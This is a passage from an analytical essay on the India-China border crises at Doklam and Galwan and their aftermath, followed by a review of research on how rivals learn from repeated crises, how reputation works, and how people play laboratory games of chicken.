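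Most of the frontier, about 3,500 kilometres long, follows a Line of Actual Control between the areas each army holds. The two governments have never agreed on exactly where it runs, so patrols sometimes meet in places that both consider their own. The disagreement has persisted even though, as Fravel (2026) notes in *China and the border dispute with India from 1962 to 2020*, the two countries held border talks every year from 1981 until the Galwan clash.

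### The road at Doklam

Doklam is a plateau of 89 square kilometres near the point where China, India and Bhutan meet. China and Bhutan both claim it. India does not, but a ridge there overlooks the Siliguri Corridor, the narrow strip of land that connects India's northeast to the rest of the country. According to Rediff (2021), China has been offering since 1990 to drop its claim to 495 square kilometres in the north if Bhutan gives up 269 in the west, including Doklam.

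On 16 June 2017 Chinese soldiers began building a road across the Doklam plateau towards a Bhutanese army camp. Bhutan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected that this broke agreements of 1988 and 1998, in which both countries had promised not to change the status quo before they settled the boundary. On 18 June Indian troops crossed from their post at Doka La and blocked the work. In its *Full text of facts and China's position concerning Indian border troops' crossing* (2017), China's foreign ministry counted more than 270 Indian soldiers with two bulldozers on the first day, and just over 40 soldiers still there at the end of July.

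India said it had acted in coordination with Bhutan. Wuthnow, Limaye and Samaranayake (2018), in *Doklam, One Year Later*, found no evidence that Bhutan had asked for help.

As in the Taiwan Strait, both sides said they were defending the status quo. China cited a border convention it had signed with Britain in 1890 and accused India of crossing a settled boundary. India replied that the three countries had not yet agreed where their borders meet, and that China was prejudging the matter by building the road. China demanded that India withdraw immediately and unconditionally, and the state-owned *Global Times* suggested that India might need to "be taught a second lesson" after 1962, according to FPRI (2017), an American think tank.

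### Did China yield or wait?

The standoff ended on 28 August, after 73 days. India announced that both sides' troops were disengaging from the "face-off site", while China announced that India had withdrawn its "trespassing personnel". The statements were compatible because Indian troops left first and China then removed its road-building equipment. Neither government published the terms. According to China Daily's *Border plan assessment is in works* (2017), a Chinese spokeswoman said only that future construction would depend on the weather and "all related factors".

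Mastro and Tarapore (2017), in *Countering Chinese Coercion*, argued that Doklam showed how to thwart Chinese pressure. India had put soldiers in front of the bulldozers, so China could continue only by using force. Fravel (2017), in *Why India Did Not 'Win' the Standoff with China*, objected that China had kept its claim and its existing road, and had other reasons to settle. It was about to host a summit that Prime Minister Modi was due to attend, and a Communist Party congress was set for October. India also had an unusual local advantage, with a post a hundred metres away and large reserves nearby.

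China then strengthened its position. It had patrolled Doklam without keeping a garrison there, but about 1,600 Chinese troops reportedly stayed through the following winter. In March 2018 India's defence minister said they had built sentry posts, trenches and helipads. Chatham House's *China's high-stakes incursion in the heights of Bhutan* (2022) describes Pangda, a new Chinese village of about 124 people two kilometres inside Bhutan, and further projects beside the site of the standoff. By 2024 China had built 22 villages and settlements on land generally considered Bhutanese, according to Robert Barnett's *Forceful Diplomacy* (2024). Barnett believes that China built eight of them, in western Bhutan, because it wants Doklam. Work on the first village began in 2016, before the standoff, so the building was not simply a response to it.

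China therefore gave up the road, which India was willing to block, but continued with parts of the project in Doklam that only Bhutan had a strong reason to resist. Wuthnow and colleagues point out that this later construction was on lower ground, farther from the Indian post, and so worried India's army less. A dataset that recorded the outcome in September 2017 would probably list it as a success for India, or perhaps a compromise. Bhutan had less reason to call it a success, because it wanted China to leave the whole area as it had been before June.

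### How the Galwan clash began

The Lowy Institute's *The Crisis after the Crisis* says that in May 2020 China sent troops across the Line of Actual Control almost simultaneously at several places in Ladakh, at the western end of the border. India gives a similar account, but China says that India moved first. At a press conference on 19 June 2020, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said that India had been building roads and bridges in the Galwan Valley since April, and that its troops had crossed the line on 6 May and put up barricades.

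India had been improving its roads in the area, which may have alarmed China. But a quarrel over one valley would not explain why Chinese troops also advanced at several other places in the same month. Those advances suggest that senior commanders planned at least the deployment, whoever was responsible for the fight that followed.

On 6 June generals from both sides agreed to pull back in stages. They left the details to officers on the ground, who would have to check that the other side had gone. On the evening of 15 June an Indian colonel, Santosh Babu, led soldiers to a place that India expected the Chinese to have left. India says the Chinese had put up a structure on the Indian side of the line and had planned their attack in advance. According to Zhao, the Indians crossed the line again and attacked Chinese soldiers who had come to negotiate.

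The two sides fought for hours in the dark with stones, iron bars and clubs studded with nails, on steep ground above a freezing river. Babu and 19 other Indian soldiers died. The Indian army first announced three deaths, then said that 17 badly injured men had also died after exposure to sub-zero temperatures. China gave no figure for eight months. In February 2021 it acknowledged four deaths, one by drowning. Some foreign reports put the Chinese toll far higher, but without conclusive evidence.

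Even if one side planned the attack, neither government is likely to have chosen this level of violence. Reinforcements arrived during the fight, and the cold and the river killed men who might have survived elsewhere. Schelling's idea of a risk that nobody fully controls, usually associated with missiles and bombers, also applies to this fight among a few hundred men with sticks. The leaders had little chance to learn from the danger as it grew, because the worst of it was over within a night.

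The withdrawal from Doklam was simpler because it involved one site and diplomats had settled the terms before the troops moved. At Galwan the pull-back was partial, and the soldiers had to check each other's compliance at close quarters without agreeing on where the line was. These differences plausibly explain why only one standoff turned deadly, but two cases are too few to rule out luck. Soldiers pushed each other at Doklam too, and a bad fall there might have started a similar fight.

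### The rule against firearms

Before Galwan, nobody had died in a clash on this border since 1975, when Chinese troops shot four Indian soldiers. A 1996 agreement forbids both sides from opening fire within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control. A 2005 protocol adds that soldiers who meet face to face must not use or threaten force. The soldiers at Galwan violated the protocol by fighting, but they did not open fire.

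After the clash, Indian opposition politicians asked why the government had sent soldiers into danger unarmed. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, replied that the soldiers had carried weapons but followed a long-standing practice of not using firearms in face-offs. If he was right, they did not fire even when they were losing a deadly fight.

This restraint probably saved lives and made further escalation less likely. A soldier with a club can hurt only people within reach, while gunfire could have drawn in every armed man in the valley and then the artillery behind them. The rule against shooting may also have made fights more likely to start, since soldiers who expect no gunfire have less reason to avoid a shove. This resembles the stability–instability paradox on a very small scale. Soldiers had brought nail-studded clubs, which the agreements did not specifically ban.

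The rule against firearms was probably not the only thing that kept the two armies from shooting at each other, since they continued to hold back after it weakened. After Galwan, India reportedly allowed its commanders to use firearms in extraordinary circumstances. In September 2020 each side accused the other of firing warning shots, the first gunfire on the border in 45 years, but nobody was hurt. In December 2022 hundreds of soldiers fought in the eastern sector, again with clubs, and nobody died. Neither government wanted a war, and the practice of avoiding gunfire gave their soldiers a clear limit.

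Both governments also tried to calm public opinion. The editor of the *Global Times* said China was withholding its casualty count so that people in the two countries would not compare losses. On 19 June Modi told opposition leaders that no outsider was inside Indian territory. His statement reduced the pressure on him to retaliate, but it undercut India's complaint that China had crossed the line. Within hours China claimed the whole Galwan Valley, according to Scroll.in.

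### The Kailash heights

In August, China still held ground that India had patrolled before May, including part of the north bank of Pangong Lake. India now had to compel China to leave, but attacking would have meant war. On the night of 29–30 August, Indian troops instead occupied empty heights in the Kailash range, south of the lake, overlooking a Chinese garrison. India said it acted to prevent a Chinese move, while China accused India of crossing the Line of Actual Control.

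India had answered one fait accompli with another, which gave it something to trade but was also dangerous. General M. M. Naravane, then head of the Indian army, later wrote that Chinese tanks had advanced towards one of the passes on the night of 31 August. When he asked for instructions, the defence minister told him to do whatever he thought appropriate. Naravane did not open fire, and the tanks stopped. The political leaders had still left the decision to a soldier, although this time he was a general in Delhi rather than a colonel on a ridge.

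In February 2021 India gave up the heights, and both armies withdrew from the banks of the lake. Similar pull-backs followed elsewhere, most of them creating buffer zones where neither side would patrol.

| Area | Date | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Galwan Valley | July 2020 | Buffer zone |
| Pangong Lake | February 2021 | Buffer zone on the north bank; India left the Kailash heights |
| Gogra | August 2021 | Buffer zone |
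| Hot Springs | September 2022 | Buffer zone |
| Depsang and Demchok | October 2024 | Patrols resumed under agreed rules |

### Compromise or loss?

India had wanted to return to the positions of April 2020. Its government says it gave up no territory and that both sides accepted the same temporary limits. Critics in India reply that the buffer zones cover land Indian troops used to patrol. In a paper that became public in January 2023, a senior police officer in Ladakh wrote that India no longer had a presence at 26 of 65 patrol points.

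The buffer zones look like a compromise on paper but a modest loss for India in practice. As with Cuba, the judgment depends on the starting point. Compared with the summer of 2020, the Pangong deal was a compromise, because China left land it had occupied and India left the Kailash heights. Compared with April 2020, both armies lost the right to patrol part of the north bank, but India lost more overall if the critics are right about where the other zones lie. India also gave up the heights, its best bargaining chip, while Chinese troops were still blocking its patrols at Depsang, and an agreement there took more than three and a half years longer.

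China's gains also had drawbacks. *China Has Lost India* (2022), an essay first published in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that China's actions on the border turned India from competitive engagement to something closer to "armed coexistence". Some Indian writers see the result as a success. Deshpande's *India and China Hold the Line* argues that India's willingness to fight at Galwan showed its resolve not to back down. In 2023, Project Syndicate's *The Sino-Indian Rivalry Is Reshaping Asia* described a stalemate in a border fight that China's leader, Xi Jinping, could not win. China has continued to present Galwan as an Indian provocation, so by its own account it has no aggression to apologize for.

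### The border since 2024

On 21 October 2024 India announced the arrangement for Depsang and Demchok, and two days later Modi met Xi in Russia. The agreement restored patrols at those two places but left in place the buffer zones elsewhere and the large forces that both countries had brought to the border.

India's defence ministry reported a significant reduction in Chinese deployments during 2025 but still counted ten brigade-sized forces along the line and in training areas, according to Pasricha (2026), in *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*. The ministry gave no figures for India's own troops. In September 2026 Xi visited India for the first time in seven years.

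By then tension had moved to the eastern end of the border, in Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. According to *India-China Military Talks Focus On Arunachal Tensions* (Bhattacharjya, 2026), local people had reported Chinese troops and graffiti there since July. In October the outgoing head of India's border police said face-offs were continuing at several places. India blamed Chinese troops for leaving agreed patrol routes, and China said it had kept to the rules. *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs 'transgression, not intrusion'* (Sultan, 2026) reports that the state's chief minister, Pema Khandu, said patrols from both sides sometimes crossed.

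The two armies have added a channel for handling such incidents. On 6 and 7 September senior commanders held their first such meeting in the eastern sector, one day on each side of the line, according to The Pioneer's *Indian, Chinese armies hold two sessions of high-level dialogue on border situation* (2026). They held further talks in the autumn, and by late November a source told Bhattacharjya that "de-escalation was visible". Generals had also met before the Galwan clash without preventing it, so the new channel will help most if commanders use it to agree exactly where each patrol may go and how to check a withdrawal without sending soldiers to confront each other.

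## What rivals learn from one crisis to the next

The next major standoff between India and China after Doklam came almost three years later and was deadlier. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin and Cuba in quick succession, then had no comparable confrontation for at least a decade. So it is unclear whether repeated crises make rivals more cautious or less willing to back down. This matters because long rivalries produce many crises, and a risk that looks small in any one of them can become large over the whole series.

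### Why losers turn tougher

In 1983, Russell Leng, a political scientist at Middlebury College, compared how evenly matched states bargained in successive crises with each other. A state that loses to a much stronger opponent may simply have been too weak, but one that loses to an equal has more reason to think it bargained badly. According to Leng's later article *Crisis Learning Games*, the study found that states that failed in one crisis were likely to bargain more coercively in the next. Goertz (1994), in *Enduring rivalries, or plus ça change …*, adds that in Leng's study repeated military conflict between two countries often ended in war, and that war rarely broke out without earlier disputes.

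Leng's explanation is that many leaders hold realpolitik beliefs, meaning they expect other states to respect power and exploit weakness. Such leaders tend to blame a defeat on having been too soft.

Winners can learn a bad lesson too. An essay in E-International Relations points out that successful people tend to play down luck and exaggerate their own skill. They may also lack important facts. Almost all American officials drew their lessons from Cuba without knowing about the secret trade over Turkey, so they could easily conclude that firmness alone had worked. This is dangerous in a game of chicken, because the winner expects the loser to yield again while the loser plans to stand firm next time.

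*Crisis Learning Games* models the problem with four games, covering nuclear and non-nuclear crises between equal and unequal players. Each player has three options instead of two, moves in turn and looks several moves ahead. In these games, shifting to coercion tends to produce results the players don't want, and much depends on their opening moves. Without the realpolitik lessons, the games favour opening cooperatively and then answering each move in kind (tit-for-tat). However, the games assume that each side knows how the other ranks the outcomes. In a real crisis, an opponent who is unsure of the other side's ranking may take a cooperative opening as a sign of weakness.

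Leng's historical study covers only rivals that had repeated crises, so it leaves out any that learned enough caution from their first crisis to avoid a second. Its finding is therefore better evidence of how rivals harden than of how often they do.

### Three long rivalries

Leng (2000), in *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises*, examined three pairs of rivals: the United States and the Soviet Union, Egypt and Israel, and India and Pakistan. In the quarter-century after the Second World War, these rivals went through twelve major crises and fought seven wars. None of the wars was between the superpowers. Leng wrote a narrative of each crisis, charted how it escalated, and traced the lessons that leaders took into the next one.

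Those lessons most often led to tactics that increased hostility and made war more likely in later disputes. Leng found realpolitik beliefs in all three rivalries, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to one country's politics or one region's quarrels. But leaders have reason to cite lessons that support what they already want to do, so a stated lesson may not be the real cause of a tougher policy. For example, a general who wants more troops can say that the last crisis showed the need for them.

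Leng also found that rivals in the Middle East and South Asia took greater risks in later crises after the superpowers had mediated their earlier crises and wars. Pakistan's planners in 1999, who counted on foreign pressure for a ceasefire, fit this pattern. A book reviewed in South Asian Voices treats the United States as central to managing the Kargil, 2001–02 and Mumbai crises. If that is right, India and Pakistan may have been learning to bargain through Washington as well as to deal with each other.

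Mediation could still be worthwhile if it stops a war now but somewhat increases the risk of conflict later. To find out, researchers would need to know how the same crises would have ended without mediation.

### How risk adds up

Suppose each crisis between two rivals carries a 1% chance of war, and no crisis affects the next. The chance of at least one war in ten crises is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. In the ICB data, 17% of crises since 1945 became full-scale wars. At that rate, the chance of at least one war in five crises is 61%.

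These figures are correct only if the crises are independent, and they aren't independent if rivals learn from them. If the risk of war starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each crisis, the chance of at least one war in ten crises is about 43%. If it starts at 1% and halves each time, the chance is only about 2%. The first crisis carries the same risk in both cases, so even a perfect estimate of that risk would do little to predict the chance of war over all ten.

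Risk can also seem to change when nobody has learned anything. Suppose that half of all rivalries have a 1% risk of war in every crisis and the other half have a 33% risk, so the average is 17%. Many of the dangerous pairs will soon go to war. Among the pairs that get through four crises without war, only about one in six is dangerous, and the average risk in the fifth crisis is about 6.5%. An observer might conclude that these rivals had become more cautious, although none of them had changed.

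If some pairs of rivals have a quarrel that makes both crises and wars more likely, pairs with many past crises will also have more wars, even if no crisis makes the next one worse. To show that crises themselves harden rivals, a researcher has to separate the effect of past crises from the effect of the quarrel.

In *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation*, Colaresi and Thompson (2002) start from the idea that conflict works differently inside a rivalry than outside one, and compare two ways of identifying rivals. One is protracted conflict, the concept the ICB project uses. The other is strategic rivalry, in which governments see each other as threatening competitors. The concepts overlap in stressing historical context but are not identical. The choice matters because a researcher who identifies rivals by how often they have fought will find it hard to tell whether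 the rivalry caused the fighting or resulted from it.

In *Precrisis military hostility and escalation in international crises*, Levin-Banchik (2021) proposes a mechanism called population fatigue. Military hostility before a crisis disrupts people's daily lives, so they demand a harsher response. Leaders who show restraint risk even greater dissatisfaction if the attacks resume, so they might respond more harshly even if they privately think restraint is wiser. India's stronger responses to attacks since 2016 are consistent with this mechanism, but also with growing confidence in its air power.

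### Does yielding invite another challenge?

Leaders often stand firm because they fear that yielding once will encourage others to test them. President Truman justified fighting in Korea by saying that failing to respond would invite aggression elsewhere, and Schelling made a similar argument. On this view, a state that yields gets a reputation for lacking resolve, which makes its later threats and promises less believable.

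The political scientists Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubt that leaders expect an adversary that backed down in one crisis to back down in the next. Drawing on psychological research about how people explain behavior, Mercer argues that leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to its circumstances, not its character, so they don't expect it to yield again. They are more likely to see an adversary that stands firm as resolute by nature. In Mercer's theory, a state can therefore gain a reputation for resolve among its adversaries but not one for weakness.

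Press studied how Nazi leaders judged their opponents in the 1930s and how American policy-makers judged the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In both cases, leaders based their predictions on the other side's current power and interests. Press did not find that they relied on whether that side had backed down before.

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) used militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001 to test whether a state's reputation affects how often other states start new disputes with it. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and a good one if it had used force and won. They gave each reputation the most weight in the following year and reduced it to zero over a decade. They also allowed for military and economic strength, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes the state had recently been in.

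| Comparison | Chance of facing a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with no yielding in ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the opponent to which it yielded | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, compared with no such yielding in ten years | More than 15 times as high for a new territorial challenge |
| No military victory in ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

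A state's record still mattered after its leader changed. But yielding over issues other than territory had a much smaller effect on new territorial challenges, and that effect was not statistically significant. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore reject the strong version of Schelling's argument, that backing down anywhere damages a state's credibility everywhere.

### Why the two sides found different things

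Press looked for reputation in what leaders said and wrote during crises, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked at whether a challenge occurred at all. *Revisiting Reputation* argues that a state's record matters most before a crisis begins. By the time troops are moving, leaders have already used the record to judge how much their opponent cares, and they concentrate on new information. When they explain a prediction, they may cite the opponent's interests without mentioning an earlier retreat that shaped their view of those interests.

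Britain's reputation influenced Argentina's decision to invade the Falkland Islands in 1982. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought that Britain would not fight for the islands because it had preferred to make deals since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. The Argentines discussed this record before the invasion, so a researcher who read only the papers from the crisis itself would miss the discussion. Britain did fight, so its reputation was a poor guide to its behavior.

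Reputation may also change what challengers ask for. If they expect a state to yield, they may demand more from it, and it may refuse the larger demand. Two states with different reputations could then yield equally often in crises, even though challengers demanded more from one than from the other.

The statistics also have weaknesses. A government may yield because its army is unprepared or its politics are in turmoil, and a challenger who sees the same weakness may take advantage of it without considering the state's record. One of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's tests controlled for lasting differences between pairs of states, but that would not account for a temporary weakness. Outcomes in the dispute data are also unreliable, although Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found a similar effect when they used the ICB data to identify which states had backed down. The very large figure for territory probably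 includes quarrels that resumed because the first concession had not settled them.

In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite evidence from outside interstate crises, including findings that governments are more likely to face further challenges if they make concessions to separatist rebels. A critic replied in the same publication that a state's past behavior probably does influence potential adversaries, but that the United States need not intervene in one country to coerce another. The two sides disagree less than they first seem to, since the statistical effects are also weaker when the issue or the opponent changes.

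Even if yielding does invite later disputes, that may not justify standing firm. Suppose yielding at first doubles an opponent's chance of starting a dispute in any year from 2% to 4%, and the increase shrinks evenly to nothing over ten years. The concession would then lead to about 0.11 extra disputes. If 5% of disputes become wars, as in the confrontation data, it would add about half a percentage point to the risk of war with that opponent. Disputes started by other observers would add to this risk, and the state would also lose whatever it conceded. But if standing firm carried a 5% risk of war today, protecting a reputation would be a poor reason to take that risk.

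The findings of Leng and of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo can both be true. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research by Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic showing that, among long-term rivals, states that backed down in one crisis were more likely to start a later dispute. A state that yields may therefore face more challenges and also be readier to challenge others. Opponents who correctly judge that it was irresolute in the last crisis could still be wrong to expect the same in the next.

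### What followed Cuba, the 1996 crisis and Kargil

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, and that August they signed a treaty with Britain banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The Soviet Union also expanded its missile force until it roughly matched the American one.

After the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis, China bought Russian destroyers and submarines and built missiles that could threaten American ships and bases. In 1998 it also agreed with the United States to hold regular talks on military safety at sea.

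After Kargil, Indian leaders spoke more openly about fighting a limited war without provoking a nuclear one. India's slow mobilization in 2001–02 led its army to plan for smaller forces that could attack within days. Pakistan developed a short-range nuclear missile to use against such an attack. In 2005 the two countries agreed to warn each other before testing ballistic missiles.

These changes also had causes other than the crises. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and China's growing economy would probably have paid for a larger navy anyway. But all three pairs of rivals took some steps to avoid an accidental war while preparing to do better in the next confrontation. Neither side gains from an accident, so they could agree on a hotline or a warning system without settling their quarrel. Each side could also develop new weapons and war plans without the other's agreement.

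## Laboratory games of chicken

Since the 1960s, psychologists and economists have had students play small-scale games of chicken. They set the payoffs, give many people the same choice, and compare how often the players yield with how often they would yield in equilibrium. They can also change the payoffs and run the game again, whereas nobody can rerun the Cuban Missile Crisis with the threat of a more destructive war to see whether the leaders would yield sooner.

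### The first experiments

In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah had people play five versions of chicken in which the payoff for a crash ranged from −3 to −40. If the other payoffs are 1, 0 and −1, as in the earlier example, the equilibrium chance of standing firm falls from 33% to less than 3% over that range. Colman (1979), in *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games*, gives conflicting accounts of the results. He first writes that players yielded more often in the less dangerous versions, but then concludes from this and other studies that players yield more as the crash gets worse.

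A 1960 experiment that Colman also describes supports the second account. J. Sayer Minas and colleagues used two games of chicken, one with a worse crash than the other. The more dangerous game produced fewer crashes and more rounds in which exactly one player yielded.

Most experiments in this period used the prisoner's dilemma instead of chicken. Its payoffs are similar, except that yielding to an opponent who stands firm is worse than a clash. In a single round, a player who cares only about the payoffs should therefore always stand firm. In two of the studies Colman reviews, people yielded more often in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, as the theory predicts.

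The two games also differ in how people treat a stubborn opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more with an opponent who always cooperated than with one who never did. In chicken, the psychologist Vello Sermat found in 1967 that people yielded more to an opponent who always stood firm and took advantage of one who yielded. However, the experimenter had fixed the opponent's choices in advance, so the players could not have influenced them.

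*War Hawks and Peace Doves*, by Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, reports a famous experiment that used the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma rather than chicken. The paper notes that its illustrative version of the game would become chicken if the payoff for mutual refusal were −25 instead of 0. The experiment is still useful because players could give way by degrees. In each of 55 rounds, a player chose how many of 20 tokens to turn from white to blue. For half of the 64 pairs, the white side showed a missile and the blue side a factory. Each player earned two units for every token the opponent turned and lost one for every token they turned themselves.

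By the last five rounds, 26 pairs were turning nearly all their tokens, 17 were turning almost none, and 21 were in between. Most pairs had therefore moved to one extreme, although they could have stopped anywhere. The players' scores on personality questionnaires were poor predictors of where a pair would end up. One active supporter of disarmament repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense, and explained that the chance of a big gain had been too tempting. Mutual refusal leaves both players worse off in chicken than in this game, so fewer pairs might have settled on it.

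### How close players come to the equilibrium

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, provide a clear test of the equilibrium. In their game, a player earned 15 for standing firm alone, 9 if both yielded, 3 for yielding alone and nothing in a crash. The equilibrium probability of standing firm is therefore

(15 − 9) / ((15 − 9) + (3 − 0)) = 2/3

If opponents stand firm two-thirds of the time, a player earns 5 on average from either choice, so they can't gain by switching. Two players who each stand firm with that probability will crash 44% of the time.

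The 94 players were students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They played in groups of 10 or 12, each against everyone else in the group at once. During a two-minute period they could switch between yielding and standing firm as often as they liked, and their earnings changed from moment to moment. The experimenters assigned the first choices at random, so about half the players stood firm at the start. Within seconds the share rose to about two-thirds and stayed there. A pair earned 18 in total unless it crashed, so the crash rate can be calculated from the shortfall in earnings. It was about 45% by the end of a period.

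Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007), in *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, also found play close to the equilibrium prediction in the snowdrift game, which has the same order of payoffs as chicken. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would like the other to clear it, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. At the University of Lausanne, 24 pairs of students played this game for 12 rounds, and the four highest scorers won up to 40 Swiss francs each. In equilibrium, players would shovel half the time, and the students did so 48% of the time. Another 24 pairs played a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated 29% of the time, although the prediction for a single round is zero.

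The snowdrift players earned an average of about 145 each per round, which implies that they crashed in about 27% of rounds. They could have averaged 200 each by taking turns to shovel or by always shoveling together. Without talking, most pairs did not solve this coordination problem in twelve rounds together.

*Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game* (Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram, 2008) reports an experiment in which 94 students at the University of Bari played in pairs for 20,000 lire, then worth about €10. If both yielded, they split the money equally. If only one stood firm, that player took three-quarters, and if both did, neither got anything. Players could choose one action outright or set the odds for a random draw between the two. In equilibrium they would stand firm half the time, but they yielded somewhat more often than that. About 44% chose to yield for certain and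 26% to stand firm.

In Colman's own experiment, by contrast, players yielded less often than predicted. The 80 students at the University of Leicester played 30 rounds and yielded 40% of the time, compared with 50% in equilibrium.

The table lists the payoffs in this order: standing firm alone, both yielding, yielding alone, and a crash. In the experiment in the last row, Oprea and colleagues split each group in two, and each player faced only players from the other half.

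| Experiment | Payoffs | Predicted yielding | Observed yielding | Predicted crashes | Observed crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colman | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 50% | 40% | 25% | Not reported |
| Kümmerli and colleagues | 300, 200, 100, 0 | 50% | 48% | 25% | 27% |
| Neugebauer and colleagues, first choice | ¾, ½, ¼, 0 of the money | 50% | 44% always, 26% never, the rest mixed | 25% | Not reported |
| Oprea and colleagues, whole group | 15, 9, 3, 0 | 33% | About 33% | 44% | About 45% |
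| Oprea and colleagues, split group | 15, 9, 3, 0 | 50% | About 42% | 0% | About 23% |

The equilibrium predicts these averages fairly well, but that does not show that individuals choose at random, as the theory describes. Oprea and colleagues found signs that many players specialized. If two-thirds of a group always stand firm and the rest always yield, the average is the same as if everyone stood firm two-thirds of the time. The difference matters to anyone facing a particular opponent, because past choices are a good guide to what a specialist will do next, but not to what a randomizer will do.

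### How one side becomes the hawks

In half of the periods, Oprea and colleagues divided each group in two and matched each player only with players in the other half. The payoffs and the screen stayed the same, and nobody told the players which rule applied. In theory, one half should become all hawks and the other all doves, with no crashes. The hawks would earn 15 each and the doves 3.

The players moved a long way towards this very unequal result. By the end of a period, the share standing firm was about 60 percentage points higher in one half than in the other. Players in the dovish half had a selfish reason to accept their position, because they mostly faced hawks, and yielding to a hawk earned them 3 while fighting one earned them nothing.

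Which half became the hawks seems to have depended partly on luck. Each period began with randomly assigned choices. If these clearly favored the half that had been hawkish in the previous period, that half became the hawks again about 90% of the time. If they clearly favored the other half, each half was about equally likely to become the hawks.

Clear roles can therefore reduce crashes without any agreement about who deserves to win. States might be able to use roles such as challenger and defender in the same way, but they would have much less practice. The students played continuously for twenty minutes under this rule and still crashed in nearly a quarter of encounters. In an earlier experiment by Daniel Friedman, with only 10 to 16 separate rounds, players came close to the predicted split in 14% of cases. Even the long-standing rivals that Leng studied had only a handful of major crises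 each. States also often disagree about who the challenger is, as China and the United States did over Taiwan.

### Yielding once and retaliating later

After their first choice, the players in Bari had to say how they would respond to each possible move by an opponent. Most players (83%) would yield, or lean towards yielding, to an opponent who stood firm, and 61% would stand firm, or lean towards it, against one who yielded. Only 5% were reciprocators, who yield to those who yield and stand firm against those who don't.

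This is surprising because people in other experiments often pay to punish unfairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can either accept or leave both with nothing. Only 11% of the players in Bari leaned towards standing firm against a hawk, which would have cost them their quarter of the money. Neugebauer and colleagues say this is well below the usual rejection rate for an offer of a quarter in the ultimatum game.

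The chance to reply also seems to have prevented most crashes. A computer repeatedly applied the two players' replies to each other and based the payoffs on each player's most frequent action. The players earned about 10,000 lire on average, or half the available money, so there can have been very few crashes. This fits Schelling's argument about the last clear chance.

However, these players only said what they would do, and may have been calmer than someone who had just seen an opponent stand firm. In a small follow-up in Hanover, the second player saw the first player's actual move before replying. Two of the five who faced a hawk stood firm and lost everything. Five people are too few to establish a rate, but the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 83%.

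People also behave differently when they expect to meet the same opponent again. Engle-Warnick (2007), in *Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, had 44 people play twenty series of rounds, with a new partner for each series and an 80% chance of another round after each one. A player earned 180 cents for standing firm alone, 90 if both yielded, 60 for yielding alone and 30 if both stood firm. In a single round, the equilibrium chance of standing firm would be 75%.

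When the game is repeated, two purely selfish players could cooperate indefinitely. Suppose each player yields for as long as the other does, but will stand firm for the rest of the series if the other ever stands firm. A series lasts five rounds on average, so yielding throughout is worth 5 × 90, or 450 cents. A player who stands firm in the first round gets 180 cents, then at most 60 in each later round. With an average of four later rounds, that totals at most 420 cents, slightly less than yielding throughout.

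The players did not settle into this arrangement. On average they earned about 83 cents a round, more than the 67.5 they would have earned in the single-round equilibrium but less than the 90 available from mutual yielding. They also stood firm more often as the session went on, even though they had a new partner in each series. In all four sessions, players were more likely to stand firm right after an opponent had done so.

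Retaliation makes little sense for someone who expects a stubborn opponent to stay stubborn, but it may teach an opponent who can still change. This could explain why the players in Bari gave way to hawks in a single encounter while those in repeated games often hit back. Hitting back also resembles Leng's finding that states often bargain more coercively after losing to an equal.

Retaliation may work better when a player also offers a way out. Santa-Barbara (1971), in *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes*, compared pairs that reached stable cooperation with pairs that stayed in conflict, in both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In the successful pairs, one player signaled willingness to cooperate by cooperating more often than the other, but also retaliated against uncooperative moves. The pairs in conflict lacked suitable signals, firm retaliation or both. Santa-Barbara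 sorted the pairs by outcome, so the successful ones may have differed in other ways. Their mixture of firmness and concession resembles what Robert Kennedy offered Dobrynin in 1962.

### Escalating one step at a time

In most of these games, each round is a whole confrontation, but a real crisis can build through many smaller decisions. *The long road to nowhere*, an article from CeDEx, a research center at the University of Nottingham, describes an experiment that added such steps. In ordinary chicken, 37% of players carried on instead of backing down, compared with 79% in the last stage of a four-stage version with the same final payoffs. The article suggests that people get used to danger when it rises gradually.

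That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the players in the last stage had already chosen to carry on three times. Suppose 30% of people always carry on and the rest do so one time in ten. In a single round, 37% will carry on, as in the experiment. Almost everyone who reaches the fourth stage will be a person who always carries on, so the rate there will be close to 100% even though nobody has changed their behavior.

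But this selection effect cannot increase the share of *all* pairs that crash. In the same example, about 14% of pairs would crash in the single-round game and only 9% after four stages, because most pairs would include someone who dropped out. *Escalation Bargaining*, the paper on the experiment, reports that outcomes in which both players could have done better were significantly more common than in an equivalent game of chicken. If that comparison includes every pair, the stages must have made people less willing to stop. The researchers could not explain the result with their model of rational players.

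In the models of Powell and of Dixit and colleagues, each further step screens out the less resolute and frightens those who remain. The experiment suggests that people may also become harder to frighten as they continue. Players could have got used to the risk, or felt that backing down would waste what they had already endured. The two rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Groups, signals and advice

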